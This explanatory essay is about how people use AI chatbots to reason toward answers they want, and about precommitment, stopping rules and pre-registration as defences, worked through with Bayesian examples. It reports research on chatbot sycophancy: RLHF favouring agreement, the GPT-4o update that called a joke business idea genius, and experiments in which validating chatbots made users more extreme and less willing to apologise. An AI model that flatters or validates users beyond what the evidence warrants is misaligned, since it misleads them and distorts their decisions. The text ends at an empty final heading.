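# Precommitment and Pre-registration as Personal Defences Against Motivated Reasoning with AI Tools

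## How people can reason their way to a wanted answer with an AI chatbot

Precommitment is a choice a person makes now that limits or fixes what they will do later. Pre-registration is a form of precommitment in which scientists file a dated, written record of their hypotheses and methods of analysis before they see the data, so that they cannot choose the analysis afterwards by its result. Both are possible defences against motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude give people a new way to reason like this. A user who wants a certain answer can phrase the question to get it, ask again if it doesn't come, and count only the replies they like. The question here is whether rules set before the conversation can prevent this, and much of the relevant evidence comes from settings that don't involve AI.

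### Wanting an answer and merely expecting one

Motivated reasoning overlaps with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. The classic example in which people had no stake in the answer is a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes how participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them by proposing other triplets and hearing whether each one fitted. People typically guessed "successive even numbers" and then tested the guess with more successive even numbers. If the real rule was "any numbers increasing in size", every such test came back positive and they did not discover their mistake.

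The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave participants an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had more reason to want the claim to be false, found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way among men, who presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine beforehand. The gap among women appeared only when the article described the health risks as serious.

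Few real situations cleanly separate what people want to be true from what they already believe. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out that the two are very often the same, so both predict the same biased judgment. They cite a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that measured both. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of a fictitious study. Some knew the study's results and others did not. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias.

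*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the most influential account of how wishes affect reasoning, argues that people are not free to believe whatever they like. Someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and adopts the conclusion only if the attempt succeeds. People search memory for facts and rules of inference that support the conclusion, and combine these into new beliefs when their existing beliefs are not enough. They feel objective because they do not notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind, and perhaps produced an equally good case for the opposite view.

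Kunda reviews several findings that show this constraint. In a second caffeine study, people with a reason to reject the evidence rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still recognised the methods' strengths. In another experiment, people tended to rate themselves above average on loosely defined traits, where each person could choose a flattering meaning. This tendency shrank when the experimenters asked them to use a specific definition.

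Telling people that they would have to justify their judgments to others made them less biased, but only if they heard this before they saw the information. Hearing it afterwards, just before judging, had no effect. This gives some support to rules made in advance. However, Kunda also describes a study in which people who expected to justify themselves were more easily swayed by irrelevant details, because taking more care helps only if people have a better method to use.

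If Kunda is right, the difficulty of finding a respectable argument is part of what stops people from believing what they want to believe. A chatbot makes such arguments much easier to find.

### Five points at which the wish can enter

Suppose a woman wants to leave her salaried job to open a café, and she asks a chatbot about the plan, hoping to hear that it is sound. People often ask chatbots for personal guidance. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026. Roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers.

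Someone who wants to open a café can reveal that wish in how she words her question. "Would it be brave to leave my job and open a café?" invites a different reply from "What would a café have to earn to replace my salary?" The model can pick up her opinion even if she doesn't state it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note that framing or tone can imply a belief. She can also repeat the mistake of Wason's participants by asking only questions she expects to be answered yes, such as "Do people like independent cafés?" and "Is good coffee popular?" Each yes feels like support, but she would get the same answer even if her own café were certain to fail. Nickerson expresses this as a ratio: the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the ratio is close to 1, the observation provides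 almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis.

The chatbot also has little information about her café beyond what she types. She mentions her years of baking and the empty shop by the station, but leaves out that the last two tenants closed within a year. The omission need not be deliberate. In one experiment Kunda reviews, researchers led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. The first group recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and recalled them sooner, than the second. Anthropic lists one-sided accounts like hers among the things that make it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

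A third way for a user to reach the answer she wants is to keep asking until she gets it. A chatbot composes its replies partly by chance, so the same question can produce a different answer, and she can also reword it, start a new conversation or object to the reply. One line of research that Hutmacher and colleagues describe holds that people accept welcome information quickly and reserve careful thought for unwelcome information. A user who behaves this way will keep asking until she gets a welcome answer and then stop, which biases the final answer even if no single reply is biased.

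Objecting may also change the replies. In Anthropic's data, Claude agreed excessively in 18% of the guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. An automated grader produced those figures. Conversations with pushback probably differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that objecting caused the difference.

Suppose the prospective café owner now has one encouraging reply and one discouraging one. She may judge them unequally, as participants did in a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper that Kunda describes. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each side faulted the methods of the study it disliked, citing problems such as sample size and missing controls, and came away with more extreme views. Before the experimenters handed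 out lists of methodological criticisms, however, a single study swayed both sides towards its finding. The café owner can get a similar list by asking the chatbot "What might be wrong with that argument?", and she could favour the answer she wants by asking this only after the discouraging reply.

Hutmacher and colleagues regard this uneven evaluation as the clearest form of motivated reasoning. The evidence on memory, the fifth point, is weaker. They cite a meta-analysis in which people remembered information that fit their views better than information that didn't, but the effect was small and varied considerably between studies. One likely reason is that people sometimes remember an opposing argument because they want to rebut it. Still, three weeks later she may recall that "the chatbot liked the idea" and forget the conditions it attached. An advantage of chatbots over a conversation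 with a friend is that there is usually a transcript to reread.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

People can also reason their way to a wanted answer with a library or a search engine, but chatbots add sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence warrants. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than human advice-givers did.

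The way companies train these systems is part of the explanation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer. Developers use those choices to build a reward model, a second program that predicts how much people will like a given reply. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, those replies will score higher, and the chatbot will gradually come to agree more.

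Shapira and colleagues work out when that drift occurs. Take a question in which the user has let slip a mistaken belief, and let *p* be the probability that the chatbot, before this stage of training, goes along with it. For a small amount of training, of strength β, their result comes to:

change in *p* ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies)

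Only the last bracket determines the sign. The middle term measures how much the model's responses varied before training. A model that almost always corrects the error has a *p* near zero, so training hardly changes it. The formula concerns factual mistakes, but it suggests that training can shift a model's answers more on open-ended questions, where the model could easily go either way, as seems to be the case with whether to open a café.

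To see how often reward models score agreement above correction, the same researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or challenge. For each, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On most of the others, correction scored higher, and picking the highest-scoring reply made sycophancy rarer. Training on approval therefore produces flattery where people's approval leans towards it, but not in every case.

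And it often does lean that way. In the two experiments that Cheng and colleagues ran, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and trusted the sycophantic model more. (What such replies did to the participants' own judgment is a separate matter.)

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it within days. The news site VentureBeat reported a widely shared case in which ChatGPT called a joke business idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It added that ChatGPT's stored memory of a user had made the effect worse in some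 cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. When the news site Futurism told ChatGPT that its staff had quit their jobs to peel other people's oranges for money, ChatGPT congratulated them, but it was less enthusiastic about some of the site's other schemes.

Developers have since made progress in reducing sycophancy. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.7 model was half as sycophantic as its predecessor in conversations about relationships, the area the company had targeted, and had also improved in other areas. Anthropic's grader found sycophancy in only 9% of the guidance conversations in its sample. But even a perfectly candid chatbot would still answer the question the user asked, based on the facts the user gave, as many times as the user wanted.

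### What each defence is meant to guard

The simplest precommitment for the would-be café owner is to decide, before she opens the chatbot, exactly how she will word her question and how many times she will ask it. The limit on how many times she asks is a stopping rule, a rule fixed in advance for when to stop gathering evidence or asking questions.

Pre-registration would have her write down more, and date it. She would record the facts she will supply, including the closed shops, and her decision criterion, the standard by which she will judge the replies. She might write that she will stay in her job unless realistic takings cover rent, wages and a modest income within a year. The record is meant to keep her from adjusting the facts, or the weight she gives each reply, to reach the answer she wants, and she can check it later instead of relying on memory. The experiment on flattering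 self-ratings suggests that a specific standard might help, since a vague one ("a decent chance of working") lets her decide afterwards what it meant.

Either plan is easy to abandon at eleven at night after a disappointing reply. A commitment device penalises breaking a precommitment or makes breaking it impossible. For example, she could give a friend £100 and agree to forfeit it if she asks the chatbot a second time. Commitment devices are well suited to preventing repeated asking, because a breach is easy to define and the temptation comes after the rule is set.

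Consider-the-opposite requires no stake or written plan. People using it think of reasons why their view might be wrong, or ask themselves how they would judge the same evidence if it pointed the other way. It is mainly meant to change how much weight they give the chatbot's replies. For example, she could ask herself whether she would have accepted equally thin reasoning if it had advised against the café. If she does this before she starts typing, it may also remind her of some of the facts she was about to leave out.

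All of this depends on what she commits to. "I am going to open the café" is also a precommitment, but one to be wary of, because according to Nickerson's review, people who have taken a position tend to make defending it their main purpose, even if they were even-handed before.

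## What a commitment made in advance can protect in theory

Saying "I am going to open the café" commits the would-be owner to an answer. Before she opens the chatbot, she could instead commit to a decision criterion, which here is the takings the café would have to reach. She could commit to a procedure for gathering evidence, meaning the wording of her question, the facts she will supply (including the two failed shops) and the model she will use. Or she could set a stopping rule, such as a limit of five fresh chats.

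Criteria, procedures and stopping rules all leave the answer open, but none can substitute for another. For example, someone can follow a stopping rule by asking a question exactly five times even if the question is loaded.

### What asking again does to a "yes"

An example with invented figures shows how much the stopping rule matters. Suppose the chatbot endorses 70% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and the café owner initially gives her plan a 50% chance of being good. Imagine 200 people in her position, 100 with good plans and 100 with bad ones. If each asks once, 70 people with good plans and 30 with bad plans get a yes. Of those 100 endorsed plans, 70 are good, so a single yes should raise her estimate to 70%. By the same reasoning, a single no should lower it to 30%. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

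Suppose everyone who gets a no opens a fresh chat and asks again, up to five times in all, stopping at the first yes. A bad plan fails to get a yes only if all five replies are no, and the probability of that is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. So about 83 of the 100 bad plans get a yes. For a good plan, the probability of five refusals is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, so almost all 100 get one. About 183 people then hold an endorsement, 100 of them with good plans, so a yes should raise her belief only to 100/183, or about 55%, even if the same reply would have justified 70% had everyone asked only once.

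If she commits instead to asking five times and going with the majority, a good plan wins with three, four or five yeses:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

A bad plan wins the vote only 16% of the time, so a majority of yeses should raise her belief that the plan is good to 84/(84 + 16), or 84%.

| What she does | Good plans that get a "yes" | Bad plans that get a "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
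|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks once | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Asks up to five times, stops at the first yes | 99.8% | 83% | 55% | 1% |
| Asks five times, takes the majority | 84% | 16% | 84% | 16% |

She would do even better to note the vote count. A 3–2 vote justifies only 70% confidence, the same as a single yes, because two of the yeses cancel the two noes. A 4–1 vote justifies 93%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes the same point about people who consult several AI models, or one model repeatedly. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time, but an 8–6 majority is right only 84.5% of the time.

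### Why five replies are not five opinions

The 84% is calculated as if the replies were independent, like the opinions of five strangers who had each looked at the plan. But all five replies come from one model with the same training, and they are based on the same typed description. If she left the failed shops out of that description, they will be missing from all five replies.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent votes. For *n* replies whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), it is:

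effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that if the correlation between replies (ρ) is 0.5, five replies count as about 1.7 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of replies can count as more than two.

Models from different companies can make highly correlated errors. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily buy and sell calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three models made a call on the same stock in a calm market, all three calls were buys 97% of the time. The correlation of their errors was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Stock-picking may be an extreme case, since the models shared a strong lean towards buying. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026)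 found that nine AI models used to grade other models' output were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent voters, and that their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than if they had voted independently. Errors in repeated replies from a single model are presumably at least as correlated.

Zhang models correlated votes by letting the chance of a correct call vary from case to case. In the café example, this lowers the accuracy of a five-reply majority from 84% to about 76% if ρ is 0.2, and to about 72% if ρ is 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, her four extra chats add about two percentage points.

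Correlation between replies also limits the damage from repeated asking. With ρ at 0.5, only 53 of the 100 bad plans would get a yes within five tries, and that yes would justify about 63% confidence in the plan. If the model always gave the same reply, she would gain nothing by asking again. But she can still get different replies by rewording the question or arguing with the model, and the differences then reflect her wishes more than the plan's merits.

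Nor can a stopping rule rescue a chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone. If it endorsed 90% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, one yes would be worth 90/170, or 53%, however disciplined she was. (Batista and Griffiths have modelled what a sycophantic AI does to the beliefs of even a rational user.)

### If a yes counts for the plan, a no must count against it

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. If the woman had led a bad life, that proved her guilt; if she had led a good one, that proved it too, since witches take care to seem virtuous. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, uses Spee's account to introduce a rule of probability that the accusers were breaking. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E:

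P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Your confidence now must equal the average of the confidence you might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely you think each outcome is. The café owner who asks once is equally likely to hear yes or no. One answer would move her to 70% and the other to 30%, which average to 50%, where she began. If she expects the evidence to leave her more confident on average, she has made a mistake.

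The person who asks until she gets a yes, and then treats it as an ordinary yes, makes this mistake in a way she could catch beforehand. Averaged over good and bad plans, she has a 91% chance of getting her yes and raising her belief that the plan is good to 70%. If we assume that she gives up in the other 9% of cases and drops to 1%, her average belief afterwards is 64%, so just planning to ask has raised her expected confidence in the café by 14 points.

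Anyone who writes down what would raise a belief has also written down what would lower it, even if they don't notice. For the café owner who may ask up to five times, a yes should raise her belief by less than five points. Five noes must then lower it by almost 49, because she thought that outcome about eleven times less likely than a yes. If she has decided not to lower her belief after any discouraging reply, she can't justify raising it after an encouraging one.

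This doesn't guarantee that her figures are right. She could write that the chatbot endorses 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, and her figures would still be consistent. But if she would rise to 95% confidence after a yes, the same figures would require her to drop to 5% after a no. Exaggerating the chatbot's reliability is therefore a gamble only if she does it before seeing the reply.

### Whether a careful reasoner needs the rule

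An ideal reasoner who remembered every query would not need a stopping rule. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* defends the view that the decision about when to stop collecting data does not affect how strong the evidence is, as long as the reasoner applies Bayes' rule to all of it. If the café owner gets her first yes on the second attempt, the yes and the no cancel out and she should be back at 50%. A first yes on the third attempt should leave her at 30%, and on the fifth at 7%. The 55% figure is the right estimate for someone who knows that she was willing to ask up to five times but has lost count of the noes.

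Counting every answer, yes or no, also limits how far she can mislead herself. Suppose her plan is bad, and she can keep asking until yeses outnumber noes by one, which would make her 70% confident that the plan is good. She has only a 43% chance of ever reaching that level of confidence, whereas she would be certain to reach it if she counted only the yeses.

This is a good argument, and it suggests that instead of relying on willpower, she could simply keep the transcripts and count every reply. But she would have to weigh the noes as fairly as the yeses, which is hard for people who have a stake in the answer. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) gave people an IQ test and then two signals about whether they had scored in the top half. The second signal could be independent or a repeat of the first. People who saw two flattering signals rated the chance that the signals were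 independent about 4 percentage points higher than people who saw two unflattering ones. The gap disappeared when the signals were about a random draw of balls, and it was too small to noticeably change people's beliefs about their scores. But the experiment was also far simpler than a week of chats about a café.

A rule made before the evidence is in can also exclude important information. In a sixth chat, she might have learned that the station by her shop is about to close for two years. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that considering free evidence before a decision never lowers its expected value. Beddor (2019), in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, illustrates the theorem with a traveller who is confident that her flight leaves from gate G30. She loses nothing by glancing at the departures board, and doing so might save her trip. Critics of pre-registration in science raise a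 similar worry about unexpected findings.

However, Good's proof assumes that the person will update correctly on whatever she learns. Beddor argues that when she won't, avoiding evidence can be perfectly rational. For example, someone who knows she gives too much credence to anything on BuzzFeed might decide not to read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the more familiar example of people who limit the money they take to a bar because they expect their judgment to be impaired. Present bias, the tendency to overweight whatever is immediate, gives them another reason to limit it.

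The café owner therefore has to weigh the chance of a useful surprise against the chance that she will misuse the extra replies. She can reduce the risk of missing something useful by making an exception for facts that she can check outside the chatbot. The exception would cover the station closure, but not her impression that a reply seemed more thoughtful. If she uses it, she should record it as a deviation from her plan so that she can see later how often the exceptions favoured the café.

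The café owner also needs to decide beforehand which replies she may discard, because good reasons for discarding are easy to find afterwards. When the physicist Robert Millikan measured the elementary electric charge, work that helped win him the 1923 Nobel Prize, he left out droplets whose values fell too far from the plausible range. Gerald Holton went through the notebooks in 1978 and was shocked at how much contrary data had gone unreported. The philosopher Rachel Fraser sees a vicious circle in cleaning data this way. The encyclopedia also gives the defence that a jigsaw solver who completes the picture can reasonably put aside stray pieces from another box. With four yeses and one no, the café owner can use the same defence to drop the no, which takes her from 93% to 97%. If she wrote down in advance that she would discard only replies that were cut off or misread the question, she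 has to keep it.

### Resolving to ignore the other side

Resolving to ignore future counter-evidence is also a precommitment, and there is a surprisingly good argument for it, known as the dogmatism paradox, which Saul Kripke presented in a 1972 lecture. Suppose the café owner knows that her plan is sound. Any evidence against something true is misleading, so she knows that any evidence against the plan will be misleading. Since people should disregard evidence they know to be misleading, it seems to follow that she can disregard any evidence the chatbot produces against the café.

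Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once she has read a persuasive objection, she may no longer know that the plan is sound, and in that case she no longer knows that the objection is misleading. Most philosophers accept this, but Kripke noticed that it doesn't explain what is wrong with making her resolution now, while she still knows that the plan is sound.

Beddor's answer draws on a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin that afternoon that will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Since you can foresee this, you cannot rationally form the intention. Beddor argues more generally that it is irrational to intend what you know will be irrational when the time comes. Ignoring evidence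 in front of you is always irrational, so resolving to ignore it is too.

Declining to gather evidence is different, because here Beddor allows the exception for people who expect to misjudge it. A stopping rule is permissible for this reason. The café owner arranges not to get a sixth reply because she expects to treat it unfairly, which is different from resolving to ignore it. A motivated reasoner can abuse this excuse ("criticism only makes me panic, so I won't ask for any"). The café owner has a much better claim to it if her rule cuts off welcome and unwelcome replies alike than if she bans questions about the failed shops, which in practice would commit her to the answer.

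### When bias is only a different starting point

Some researchers dispute the assumption made so far, that a person who favours one side's evidence is reasoning badly. Suppose the café owner is already 90% sure, for sound reasons, that her plan is good. She thinks it equally likely that the chatbot can judge plans (with the 70% and 30% rates above) or that its replies are no better than coin tosses. If it endorses her plan, her confidence that it can judge plans should rise from 50% to 57% by Bayes' rule. If it rejects the plan, her confidence should fall to 40%. A friend who is 90% sure that the plan is bad should react in the opposite way. Each trusts the chatbot more when it agrees with them, even though neither is influenced by what they want to be true.

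Hutmacher and colleagues describe the wider dispute. Defenders argue that if people formed their outlook from experience and argument, they are right to suspect flaws in whatever contradicts it. Critics answer that this suspicion is only as sound as the outlook behind it, and that people choose which sources to trust. Others argue that a rosy view of oneself can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because it keeps people going through adversity, as it might a new café owner. Hutmacher and colleagues expect the dispute to continue, because experiments can show whether people follow Bayes' rule but not whether they should.

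Experiments can sometimes distinguish wishful thinking from prior belief, though. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as how crime had changed under Obama. Each participant gave a figure that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying the truth was above or below that figure, from a source that was either always right or always wrong. Because participants considered both messages equally likely, neither message gave them any evidence about the source. They nevertheless thought messages that suited their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. Different priors cannot explain this, because each message was relative to the participant's own estimate. The result held up in a pre-registered replication a year later.

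People rarely meet such simple messages in ordinary life. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) therefore used realistic arguments about US ballot propositions and varied the order in which people received information. Someone who updates rationally should end up with the same belief whatever the order, but a wish to reach a particular conclusion can bias how people read the arguments only if they have it beforehand. When people learned which party's supporters backed a proposition, it made no difference whether this came before or after the arguments. The order did matter when people were assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour ended up about 7% more likely to back the proposition than people arguing against. The gap was nearly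 12% among those who learned their side beforehand.

The two studies conflict on whether party loyalty alone biases people who are only weighing information. The result on arguing is more useful to the café owner. If it carries over to chatbots, she should ask the chatbot to assess the plan before she asks it to help write the pitch to the bank.

Writing the plan down also lets her run a version of these tests on herself. Suppose she records a starting belief of 50% and notes that a no would take her to 30%. The answer is no, but her belief only drops to 48%. Her prior can't explain the gap, because she already took it into account when she wrote down 30%. The reply may have been based on a mistake, but if she can't find one, the most likely explanation is that she wanted a yes.

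## Experiments on how AI advice affects people's existing leanings

How much protection the café owner needs depends partly on whether an ordinary chat would push her further towards the answer she already favours. In the experiment that covered the widest range of decisions, people who talked to a chatbot that favoured their side moved slightly away from what they had been inclined to do. Most researchers expect a chat to strengthen people's existing leanings, however, and several other experiments seem to support them.

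### How a careful user can become surer of a wrong guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a chatbot can mislead even someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly and has no wish for a particular answer. In its model, a user forms a guess about how something works and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and supply examples from the real world, but a sycophantic one supplies examples that would be typical if the guess were true. The user doesn't know this and treats each example as new evidence.

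Wason's number puzzle shows how a sycophantic chatbot can make someone confident in a false belief (the figures here are invented). Suppose a player sees 2-4-6 and thinks the rule is equally likely to be "each number is two more than the last" or "any three even numbers". Suppose also that one in ten triplets of even numbers goes up in twos. The player guesses the first, narrower rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits her guess. If she treats this as a random example of the real rule, her confidence should rise from 50% to 91%, because the narrower rule would always produce a triplet like that and the wider rule would do so only a tenth of the time. A second example, 20-22-24, takes her to 99%. If the real rule is the wider one, she is now almost certain of something false, whereas an unbiased chatbot's first example would have had a 90% chance of disproving her guess.

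Suppose there are many such players, and half guess each rule. Those who guess the narrow rule become 91% confident in it after one example. Of those who guess the wide rule, nine in ten see a triplet that rules out the narrow rule. The rest see a triplet that goes up in twos, so they also become 91% confident in the narrow rule. The average confidence in the narrow rule across all the players is still exactly 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds generally if people choose their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is.

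Individuals therefore become surer of whatever they guessed, while the group gets no closer to the truth. They make the wrong assumption about the source of the examples. A player who knew that the chatbot was choosing triplets to suit her guess would learn nothing from 8-10-12 and stay at 50%.

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people an adapted version of the puzzle. Wason's participants had proposed their own triplets, but here a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied them. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triplet, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The first triplet was always 2-4-6 and the real rule was always "three even numbers". The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the later triplets:

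| How the chatbot chose its triplets | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on which to choose (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth version, with instructions to be enthusiastic and make participants feel clever, led 11.8% of them to the rule.

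People who used the default chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. Random triplets, which were unrelated to the guesses, helped most, and people who saw them found the rule five times as often. The difference in discovery between the contradicting and confirming chatbots was small enough to be due to chance.

The confidence figure for the random group is less reliable than the others, because 16% of that group left without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The puzzle was also very different from a career decision, because it took around five minutes, nothing depended on the answer, and the only evidence people had was the triplets the chatbot chose. When the café owner asks about her plan, the chatbot can also tell her things she didn't know.

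### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested much more varied decisions. They recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 and took their 30 tasks from an existing collection, a precommitment that stopped them from picking tasks to suit a particular result. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

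Each participant did ten of the tasks. After reading about a task, they said which of two options they leaned toward, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". About a third of the time, they then decided without a chat. Otherwise, they first talked for up to four minutes to one of two chatbots, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The default chatbot had instructions meant to reproduce the style of products like ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions plus one to help participants feel confident about their leaning.

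Both chatbots were sycophantic. The researchers listed considerations for and against each choice and had another AI model record which ones came up in the conversations. Of the considerations that the default chatbot raised, 62% favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

Chatting did not push people who leaned in opposite directions further apart, as it should have if they took this one-sided advice at face value. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were about one standard deviation apart (a measure of how much individual choices vary). After a chat with the default chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of roughly a fifth, because each group had moved towards the other by about the same amount. After a chat with the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as with no chat.

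Choices moved closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. The only task with comparable evidence of choices moving apart asked people how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. The researchers found no clear difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that the chats would push people's views further apart. The survey may have encouraged that prediction, because it asked about sycophancy first.

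The 0.22 figure may exaggerate the effect somewhat. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so people who changed their answers at random could only move towards the opposite extreme, which tends to bring the groups together. When the researchers replaced the choices in those three tasks with people's confidence that an option was right, the overall estimate fell to 0.13. But random changes can't explain why people also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on the tasks with correct answers.

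The most likely explanation is that biased advice can still be informative. More than a third of the default chatbot's considerations went against the user's leaning, and people's choices converged more in conversations where it raised a larger share of opposing considerations or stated more facts. Users may also expect a chatbot to favour their leaning and correct for that. If the café owner knows that it usually gives six arguments in ten for whatever she seems to want, she can treat five in ten as evidence against that option. This would explain why the more sycophantic version had a different effect, since its bias was greater than people were used to. It also fits the finding that people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less often. However, the patterns across conversations and users are correlations, and other differences could have produced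 them.

The experiment also leaves out much of what worries us about the café owner. Few participants probably cared deeply about the outcome of a hypothetical tax bill, so the study mainly measured how the chatbot's bias affected people who had little bias of their own. Participants also had one short conversation about each task and could not start again if they disliked the reply.

Every participant stated a leaning first, including those who got no chat. For those who did, the chat opened with a ready-made message that included their leaning, though they could edit it. We therefore can't tell from the study whether stating a leaning makes people stick to it, or whether the chatbot would have given better advice without that information.

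### Quarrels and political opinions

The results look worse for chatbots when people discuss their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that AI models affirm users' actions more readily than people do, and also tested how that affirmation affects users. Their three experiments, published in *Science* in March 2026, had 2,405 participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the person whose place they took to be in the wrong, and participants read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either validated or disapproved of what they had done.

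People who discussed their own conflict with the validating chatbot rated themselves one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where the gap in feeling right was one and a half to two points. Among participants who also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those whose AI had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had validated them.

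One of the experiments casts some doubt on the idea that users correct for sycophancy. The researchers gave participants the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI system had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. Participants who saw their adviser as more objective were swayed more. Many described the sycophantic AI as "fair" or "honest", so they may not have noticed the bias, which would make it hard to correct for.

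Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar in politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

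Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain. The questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased.

In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the share of supporting arguments predicted the movement in people's choices better than flattery did. If the café owner asks the chatbot to stop complimenting her, she may therefore remove what is easiest to notice but still get the one-sided facts that do more to change her mind.

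### Why the experiments disagree

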